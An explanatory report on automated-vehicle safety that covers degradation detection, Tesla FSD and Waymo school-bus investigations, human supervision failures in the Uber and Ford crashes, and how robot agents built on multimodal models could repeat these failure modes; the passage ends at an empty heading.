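NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The rule faces a court challenge. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, while the Department of Transportation reviewed the standard.

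On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both deadlines back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The agency is still inviting comments, and the 2029 deadline stands unless it adopts the change, although its announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA said the technology had not progressed as much as it expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results support Ford's claim that sensors across the industry have the same weakness.

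*Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But both Mach-Es had AEB too, so these figures don't show that manufacturers could meet the new standard by 2029. The group's stronger argument is that the original deadline is still almost three years away, which leaves time to improve the systems that failed NHTSA's preliminary tests.

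NHTSA is also asking for data on how often AEB brakes unnecessarily and what risks this creates. Good data would make it possible to compare the danger of unnecessary braking with that of crashes like the two in 2024. If unnecessary braking rarely causes injuries, manufacturers will find it harder to justify systems that wait for so much evidence before braking at highway speeds.

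## Can a system tell when it cannot see?

In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's camera software failed to detect the stopped Elantra but reported no blockage, just as it might have on an empty road. A system can warn the driver of such a failure only if some part of it detects that the sensing has become unreliable, a task engineers call degradation detection.

Some failures are easy for a system to detect. A dead camera sends no images, and mud on the lens leaves a patch that stays still while the scene moves. Glare, fog and dust are harder to detect because the camera still delivers a plausible picture. If fog hides a stopped car, the object detector finds nothing there. The software meant to detect the fog usually works from the same images, so it may also lack the evidence it needs.

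Glare from a low sun straight ahead might wash out only 3% of the image and leave the rest sharp. A measure of overall image quality would barely change, even if that 3% contained the lane ahead.

Information from sources other than the cameras can help a system tell when it cannot see. Software can use the time and the car's location and heading to work out where the sun is relative to the car, and so predict glare without analysing an image. If a map shows lane markings for the next 200 metres and the cameras find them for only 50, visibility has probably dropped. But these checks detect conditions in which cameras often perform poorly, so they will also raise alarms when the cameras are working well enough.

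### Confidence and unfamiliar images

A detector attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, and it might seem that low scores would reveal poor sensing. That works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the detector is right. Of all the detections with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch by sorting detections into bins by confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

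ECE = sum over m of (n_m/N)*|acc_m - conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of detections in bin m, N is the total number of detections, acc_m is the share of detections in the bin that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects in fog. It gives 95% confidence to 800 of them, of which 80% are correct, and 60% confidence to the other 200, of which 50% are correct. The error is 0.8\*0.15 + 0.2\*0.10, or 0.14.

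Calibration error leaves out every object the detector missed, because a missed object has no confidence score. A detector that correctly reports one car with 100% confidence and misses 20 others has a calibration error of zero.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, trained only on clear daytime images, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection scores fell most at night, by up to 62.9%. The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so unfamiliar roads and cameras may explain part of the drop. The night images contained only 22 trucks, which counted as much towards the average score as 2,000 cars.

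A network can be confident about images unlike any it was trained on. A classifier typically assigns probabilities that add up to 100% across a fixed set of categories, and it learns the boundaries between those categories in training. An image far from every training example can still fall well inside one category's boundaries and get a high score.

Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such images by measuring how far an input, or the network's internal representation of it, lies from the training data, and raising an alarm if the distance passes a threshold. But this distance does not always reflect how dangerous an image is. A car with an odd paint job may trigger an alarm even though the object detector handles it correctly. Glare may not trigger one if the training data contained thousands of sunsets, even though it still hides whatever is behind it.

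*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers setting a different confidence threshold for each kind of weather. A lower threshold in fog could recover objects that the detector reports with low confidence, but with more false alarms. The car would first have to detect that it was in fog. The short supply of real bad-weather images also limits the evidence on such methods. Foggy Driving, one of the test sets the paper describes, has only 101 images.

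### An alarm tested in simulated fog

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA tested a different kind of monitor. They used Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs movements. Alpamayo R1 also writes a short reason for its plan, such as that the car ahead is braking. The researchers ran 1,996 recorded driving scenes through the model, then repeated each scene with noise, simulated fog or altered brightness and checked whether the written reason changed.

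When the reason changed, the planned path differed from the original by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. These figures appear to combine the differences at all 64 points along the path. If so, the typical gap at any one point was about an eighth as large, or 2.7 metres when the reason changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. A shift of 2.7 metres is still most of a lane's width.

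Treating a changed reason as an alarm caught 76.5% of unsafe cases in light fog but only 60% in heavy fog. In heavy fog, the path changed by more than 5 metres on the combined measure in 47.3% of scenes, while the reason changed in only 33.8%. Many of the changed paths may have been harmless, since heavy fog increased the average distance from the recorded path only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres.

A real car could not use this alarm as tested, because the test compares the foggy image with a clear copy of the same scene. The car could compare each reason with the one it produced a moment earlier, but reasons also change whenever the traffic does. Speed is another obstacle, because the model took at least 8 seconds per scene on the researchers' hardware, and a car at 65 mph travels more than 230 metres in that time.

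### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

The largest public investigation of degradation detection concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial automation (Level 2) system that relies entirely on cameras to detect what is on the road. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed this first phase in March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, which together killed one person and injured another.

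The fatal crash happened near Rimrock, Arizona, in late November 2023, just after 5 p.m. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic after glare caused an earlier collision on the highway. A Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that police did not charge the driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes.

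The driver was supposed to be the backup for the cameras, but both were facing the same sun. A warning that arrives when the glare is at its worst may therefore reach a driver who can't see the road either. The warning would be more useful if it came a few seconds earlier, or if the car also slowed down.

NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver to it, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD did not detect that its sensing was degraded, did not warn the driver in time, or both. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

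Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning doesn't always prevent a crash, so the update might not have prevented even those three, and it seems from the estimate that it would have made no difference to the other six.

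These crashes can't show how often the system fails. Successes are mostly missing, because there is usually no crash to report if FSD warns in time and the driver takes over. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data labelling led to under-reporting, so some failures may be missing too.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA said it was concerned about the updated detection system as well as the original, and that it would examine six more recent incidents. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

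### How early a warning has to come

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after its source first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long it stays engaged after the alert.

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph towards a dust cloud with a stopped vehicle hidden just inside it. The times below are illustrative and do not come from Tesla.

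| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud comes into view; system recognises poor visibility | 1.0 s | 29 m |
| System alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver reacts | 1.5 s | 44 m |
| Car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s^2 | 4.2 s | 60 m |

The car needs about 148 metres to stop, so if the cloud comes into view 150 metres from the stopped vehicle, it just stops in time. If recognition takes one second longer, the car hits the vehicle at about 43 mph. An alert one second before impact might appear in the car's log as a warning, but it would give this driver no time to react.

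If the system disengages as soon as it alerts the driver, nobody may be steering until the driver reacts. If it stays engaged for several seconds, it keeps driving on images it has already classified as unreliable. NHTSA therefore also asked whether the car slows, brakes or steers before the system disengages.

A degradation alert can come earlier than a collision warning because it doesn't require the system to detect a hazard. It could come as soon as fog sets in, perhaps long before there is anything to hit. But most drives in fog or at sunset don't end in a crash, so early alerts will usually seem unnecessary, and drivers may learn to ignore them. NHTSA asked Tesla which changes it had made to reduce false alarms about poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused the system to miss more real cases.

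The agency also asked about Tesla's 2024 decision to change its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. A driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, could easily miss a silent message on a screen.

Tesla's answers on the time intervals were due on 12 August. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the company had until 23 September to answer eight other requests, including those on the individual crashes and on false alarms. In early December 2026, the investigation still appeared to be open, with no recall and no published answers. Under NHTSA's usual target of 18 months, it would end by September 2027. Tesla settled the lawsuit brought by Story's daughter before a trial that might have revealed more evidence about the Arizona crash.

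### Would radar or lidar help?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that adding radar can make a car less safe, because the software may reject a good camera image when a poor radar signal conflicts with it. In messages published by Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla, Musk wrote that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". But he also conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that such radar is now widely available. They therefore disagree mostly about the quality of available radar.

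Musk's argument has some support, since ordinary radar struggles to tell overpasses from stopped cars. Radar also did little to help the Ford in Philadelphia, but a camera-only car would hardly have done better there.

The argument for using several sensors is that they fail under different conditions. Glare can overwhelm a camera, and fog and dust scatter the light it needs. Radar's radio waves are much longer than the width of a fog droplet or dust grain, so they pass through fog and dust with little loss. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness and is less vulnerable to glare, but fog and dust scatter that light too. Radar would therefore be a more useful addition than lidar for the conditions in NHTSA's investigation.

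Disagreement between sensors also helps detect degradation. If radar tracks a vehicle that the camera can't find, the car can warn the driver and slow down without first deciding which sensor is wrong. A camera-only system in fog may have no such conflict to detect. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a set of tests for multimodal models, asks them to judge what each sensor can observe in bad weather and to identify conflicts between sensors. The approach fails if ordinary radar contradicts the camera at every bridge, and a high-resolution radar that can measure an object's height would help most there.

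It isn't clear that radar would have saved Story. She was standing near stopped vehicles on a highway, and ordinary radar handles stationary objects worst. Radar would have had a better chance of helping in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, if that vehicle was moving, but NHTSA's summary doesn't give its speed.

Tesla says it has a remedy for glare, a technique it calls "direct photon counting". If normal image processing throws away detail that the camera recorded, working from the raw measurements could recover it. The technique can't recover detail where light has saturated the sensor, or remove dust from the air. Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address these problems.

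Tesla has much of the evidence that could settle the dispute. NHTSA has asked how far FSD's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and has requested any comparisons of the system's performance across versions. It has also asked for the tests and emails behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss, but the document is not public.

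Even if the document supports radar, NHTSA may not require Tesla to bring it back. The defect the agency is investigating is FSD's failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, and Tesla could try to correct that with earlier alerts and lower speeds while still using only cameras.

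## Why did human supervisors not catch the errors?

Uber, Ford and Tesla all relied on a person to act when the software made a mistake. That person was a trained employee in Uber's Tempe crash and an ordinary driver in each of the two Ford crashes, and none of the three braked before impact. Waymo's driverless cars can instead send questions to remote staff. In Austin, Texas, a wrong answer from the staff led a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus to drive past it.

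### How much warning a supervisor needs

A supervisor who gets a warning has to look up, work out what is wrong, and brake or steer. If this takes r seconds, and the car then brakes at deceleration a from speed v, it can stop short of a stationary obstacle only if the warning comes at least w seconds before impact:

w = r + v/(2a)

The second term is the stopping distance divided by the car's speed. It comes to 1.1 seconds for the Tempe car, braking as hard as police calculated it could, and 1.7 seconds for the Ford in San Antonio, braking at 1 g from 74.7 mph.

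The FHWA's normal reaction times of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds are a reasonable guide to r for someone who is watching the road, but people who have been looking elsewhere take longer. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007) in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just after drivers looked back at the road. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds inside the car, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and nobody crashed. These drivers were steering the car themselves, so someone whose car had been driving itself might well be slower.

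The table uses the 2-second response.

| Crash | Warning | Seconds before impact | Seconds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Emergency alert | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Philadelphia | Collision warning | 0 | 3.6 |
| Philadelphia | Distraction alert | 26 | 3.6 |
| San Antonio | Collision warning | Not recorded | 3.7 |
| San Antonio | Distraction alert | 8 | 3.7 |

Only the distraction alerts came early enough, and they prompted the drivers to watch the road but did not warn them of a stopped car ahead.

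About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, Uber's operator made a routine takeover 3 seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

Even a supervisor who is watching the road has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, whereas a driver who sees someone in the road brakes. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. In Tempe, the car could have stopped within Uber's braking limits if it had started braking 2.1 seconds before impact. A person braking as hard as the road allowed could have started as late as 1.1 seconds before impact. An operator who waited to see whether the car would brake therefore had at most one second to react when it didn't.

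### Why attention fades

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than the task requires, usually because the system rarely fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make its supervisor less reliable.

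The Tempe operator had completed the crash route 73 times with the car driving itself. Suppose the software made a dangerous error once in 1,000 trips. Someone who had made 73 trips would then have a 93% chance of never having seen one. A person who had never seen an error could conclude from experience that looking away was safe.

Supervisors can also miss a hazard while watching the road. In laboratory tests by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), which the NTSB cites, half of the driving scenes contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed to see a scene for about a quarter of a second to judge it with 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in 1% of scenes, people who saw each scene briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Real drivers can usually look for longer, so this figure does not measure how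 often they miss hazards, but a stationary car in the middle lane of a quiet interstate is also much rarer than one scene in 100.

Partial automation also changes where drivers look. The NTSB cites several on-road studies in which drivers did more unrelated tasks and looked away for longer at a time with the automation on than when driving themselves. In every earlier crash it investigated involving a Level 2 system, the probable cause included the driver's overreliance on the automation. The driver in the 2018 Mountain View crash was playing a game on his phone.

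### The operator in Tempe

A camera inside Uber's car recorded the operator for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during the car's first loop of the route, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the car first detected Herzberg, and lasted 5 seconds.

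According to the NTSB, records from a video service show that the safety driver's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

The operator could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. The streetlights lit Herzberg's path and nothing blocked the view. The car was leaving a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. Allowing for this, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This looks slightly too low. The agency appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of a hard stop from the time to impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would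 have covered in that time without slowing. The distances in the agency's report give about 2.6 to 4.3 seconds.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely and harder to catch. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet in each car to make the notes easier to enter. It gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator in the crash had started her training as the second person.

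If one person looks away 34% of the time, and a second does the same independently, both are looking away only 12% of the time. The second person's main job was taking notes, so the benefit of having them there might have been smaller. But their presence could also have reduced distraction, since few people would watch television at work with a colleague in the next seat.

Uber could have checked on its operators through the inward-facing camera in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually reviewed video only after someone reported a possible violation, so it probably missed other violations. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Uber had never disciplined her, and it gave her a performance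 award for the last quarter of 2017.

When testing resumed, Uber went back to two people per car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Its old rules had allowed ten hours of driving a day, with a break required only after four and a half.

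### The dispute over cause

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the operator's inattention first, followed by Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and no adequate way of dealing with complacency. The NTSB attributes all of these failings to the company's safety culture. The last factors listed are Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's light oversight of testing.

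The same report contains a good argument against that order. It calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency and concludes from decades of research that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. If the lapse was typical, Uber should have expected it. Instead, the company switched off Volvo's emergency braking, suppressed its own, and made one person the main protection against errors it knew its software would make.

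The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had limited control over the system, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

The criminal case fits her description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

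Still, Elish's idea doesn't excuse everything the operator did. Complacency might explain a wandering mind or a few long looks at a navigation screen, but streaming a show for the whole trip was a deliberate choice that broke a rule she had been taught. The NTSB distinguishes this kind of choice from complacency. The operator also had enough time to prevent the crash, unlike someone who has to take over from a failing machine with a second to spare.

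Ranking the causes matters less for preventing another crash than identifying who can make changes. Punishing one operator leaves the next one alone in the car with the same software, which seems reliable. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, NHTSA, the state of Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle administrators, which suggests that it also expected changing organisations to help more than telling operators to concentrate.

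### How BlueCruise measured attention

Ford had no supervisor to review video of its customers, so it automated the job. A camera on the steering column of the Mach-E tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the driver monitoring system classifies each gaze by zone, such as the windshield, the instruments or the central screen. Only looking at the windshield counts as attentive, and a driver who looks elsewhere for five seconds gets an alert. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more insistent, and the car eventually brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

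According to the NTSB, a single look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. This was a weakness because a driver could look down for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip without getting an alert. Such a driver would watch the road 4% of the time, and at 74.7 mph the car would travel 164 metres during each look down.

The driver in San Antonio was looking for directions to a charging station on the car's screen. In the last five seconds he looked at it for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. In between, and just before impact, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each of these looks at the road was too short for him to recognise a stopped car but long enough for the system to treat him as attentive. Each look at the screen, on its own, was under the 2-second maximum in NHTSA's guidelines for designing in-car devices.

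He had also had two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after at least five seconds of looking away. The second left him more than twice the time he needed to stop. But five seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again. The NTSB concluded that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. (The look that triggered the first alert came mostly before that period, so the total fits the last 35 seconds or so better.)

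Euro NCAP already gives its top ratings only to cars with stricter driver monitoring. It expects a warning when the driver looks away for three seconds, or when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road restarts the count, and the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road were too short to do that. It is unclear whether more alerts would have kept his eyes on the road, since the first two had little effect. A system that slowed the car when alerts kept failing would depend less on his response.

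Stricter rules will also produce more false alarms. Ford's system counted drivers as attentive only when they looked toward the windshield, so stricter rules could trigger warnings for a careful driver who checks a mirror, a side road and the speedometer in quick succession. Annoyed drivers may try to defeat the monitoring. The NTSB's evidence doesn't show how often this would happen, though the European requirements suggest the problem is manageable.

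### A phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking at the windshield for the entire five seconds before impact. An image taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object, partly out of view, at the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators tested whether the system could have misclassified a look at a phone as a look at the road. At a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, they put another driver in a stationary 2022 Mach-E, matched his position to the image and asked him to look at a series of points while they watched the system's live output.

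| Where he looked | No phone | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Low on the windshield | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right side | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left side | Instruments | Instruments | Switched between the two |

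The system estimated the direction of the driver's gaze fairly accurately, but it did not account for objects between his eyes and the windshield. A driver reading a phone held on top of the steering wheel looks in almost the same direction as one watching traffic. The camera faces the driver from below and can't detect what is in the way.

This was a small test, with one phone and one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that she could have used a phone without getting an alert, but not that she did. She was also impaired by alcohol, which the NTSB named in the probable cause along with likely phone use. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment or drowsiness. Ford has a separate function that detects drowsiness from changes in how a person steers, so it can't work while BlueCruise is steering.

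The NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 automation. The systems would have to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away short. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. In 2020, it had asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards together, but SAE never replied, and the United States still has no requirement. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles since July 2026.

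Even a system that met all of these requirements would measure only where the driver's eyes point. It might have caught the San Antonio driver, but it would be less help with someone who watches an empty road while thinking about something else and then fails to recognise a rare stopped car.

### When the remote human is wrong

Waymo's cars don't need anyone aboard to watch them. When the software's confidence is low, it can contact a remote assistance agent, who gives information or advice but doesn't drive the car. The agent answers a specific question at a specific moment, so nobody has to watch for hours while nothing happens, but this also introduces a new way for the car to make errors.

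NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*) after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations. According to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), one car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

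The cars had usually responded correctly to the bus at first but then moved too soon, as the Cruise car did in San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described the defect as cars stopping, or slowing to a stop, and then setting off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The published description doesn't establish whether the software lost track of the signals or detected them and moved the car anyway.

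Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as writing that five of the 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about its updates.

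On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Meanwhile, four cars passed the bus. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms. Another car followed it, but nobody was hurt.

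The software had stopped in the right place and sent the right question to a human agent, whose answer led to the violation. The NTSB has not yet explained that answer or said how clear the agent's video was, how long the agent looked at it, or whether the passing traffic made the bus seem inactive. Five human drivers on the same street also broke the law, though they had a much better view than the agent.

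The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the car uses it. Suppose that in one of every 50 doubtful cases, the software wrongly concludes that a bus's signals are off, and that the agent makes the same error equally often. If the car proceeds on the agent's answer alone, it will pass one active bus in 50. If it proceeds only when both conclude the signals are off, and their errors are independent, it will pass one in 2,500. The car will then sometimes wait behind a bus that has finished loading, but that seems a minor drawback when a child may be crossing.

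Waymo could also have avoided the buses. The district asked it to stop driving while students were being picked up and dropped off, and on 24 November 2025 NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, writes that Waymo refused, and that it could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. The Tempe crash is a warning against relying on safety drivers in general, but these drivers would have had an easier job because they would have been looking for one known hazard, a few hours a day, on streets where it appeared often. People detect hazards much better when they expect them.

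### Did the school bus fix work?

Incidents continued into the spring. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

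Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That reply and NHTSA's statement can both be true if the later incidents fell mainly between November and March. But citations are a weak measure, because a car can pass a bus without being cited, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

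NHTSA's statement that "most" of the incidents came after Waymo's update is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. Waymo finished the update about three months into the 2025 school year, with roughly six months left. If the fix had changed nothing, about two-thirds of that year's incidents would have come after it, even without any growth in Waymo's driving. A smaller majority would be consistent with some improvement. The agency hasn't published the count, so outsiders can't calculate the rate, but the later incidents show that the fix didn't end the problem.

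NHTSA says it will also use the query to determine what caused the later incidents. If the software was still making cars set off too early, Waymo needs a better update. If more of the incidents were like the one on East Oltorf Street, correcting the car's own decisions would not be enough, because the car would still act on a remote agent's mistake.

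## Do agents built on multimodal models fail in the same way?

In Austin, a Waymo car sent a remote agent a question and acted on the one-word answer. Some newer robots similarly pass words between parts of their own software. They run on multimodal models, which are neural networks that process both images and text. These models replace much of the pipeline that Uber and Cruise used. Investigators have published little about accidents involving such robots, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and company trials. This evidence suggests that the models avoid some of Uber's mistakes but can still misinterpret a scene, fail to retain part of it or act on an outdated description.

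### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Suppose a robot arm with two cameras receives the instruction "put the glass in the rack". A vision-language-action model (VLA) cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model processes these lists together with the instruction. An output module then produces an action, typically seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

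VLAs differ in how they produce those numbers. Some choose each one from a fixed set of values, much as a language model chooses its next word. If 256 values cover a range of 10 centimetres, neighbouring values are about 0.4 millimetres apart. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark, lists newer designs that use diffusion or flow matching, which start from random numbers and refine them into a movement. Others use action chunking, which outputs several steps at once. A one-second chunk saves computation, but the arm spends that second acting on old images unless the software interrupts it.

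Many of these models learn by imitation. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* explains that someone remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. The model never has to classify the glass.

A planner built on a vision-language model works differently because it outputs text or a call to another program. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a Google model of this kind. The model analyses the scene, plans the task and estimates progress, and it can call a VLA or another function to carry out each step. A planner might describe "an empty glass to the left of the sink" and tell the controller to pick up the empty glass. The controller may have its own camera images, but it gets the planner's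 interpretation of the scene only through those words.

Separating the planner from the controller can help. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot whose planner handled differences in how people phrased an instruction, so those differences never reached the controller, which moves the arm. But the controller then depends on the planner to interpret the instruction correctly.

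### Where the crash mechanisms could return

Suppose the glass is half full of water, and the planner describes it as empty. The description stays in the planner's context, the text and images that it processes at each step, and later steps rely on it. The controller tilts the glass to fit it into the rack and spills the water, even though the cameras showed it. Cruise's software made a similar mistake when it classified a frontal impact as a side impact and chose its next movement on that basis. The description also leaves out any uncertainty, as a bare category label does.

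A planner can also change its description too often. If it describes the scene afresh every few seconds, it might call one object a glass, then a jar, then a vase. Software that stores facts under an object's name would treat the jar as new and lose the record that the glass was full, much as Uber's software lost Herzberg's tracking history. Matching names is harder than matching Uber's four categories, because "cup" and "mug" could refer to one object or two. Even if each description is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, a robot that describes the scene 20 times during a task has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong.

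Many VLAs process only the latest images or a short history, so they may soon lose all trace of a person who walks behind a cabinet. A longer memory takes up more of the context. If each image takes 256 tokens, the units in which a language model processes its input, and two cameras each supply ten images a second, a context of a million tokens would fill up in just over three minutes. Designers can keep fewer images or replace old ones with a written summary, but if the summary leaves out the person behind the cabinet, the planner has no record of them.

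Agents can also fail to detect physical contact. Cruise's car did not recognise that a pedestrian was underneath it, and some robots have no sense of touch. The interviewee in Scientific American learned on a visit to the robotics company Physical Intelligence that its robots used no force sensing. They could still insert keys and spread peanut butter using vision alone, but a robot like this has to infer contact from images, and its own hand may block the view.

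A correct description can also arrive too late. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that direct robots, names the long delay between commands as a current limitation. If the delay is two seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres before the next command. Google's Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots must time their decisions to the speed of the physical world. A fast controller can react between commands, but only to hazards it can detect itself.

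All of these errors can happen by accident, and people can also cause them deliberately with misleading images or instructions.

### How small errors compound

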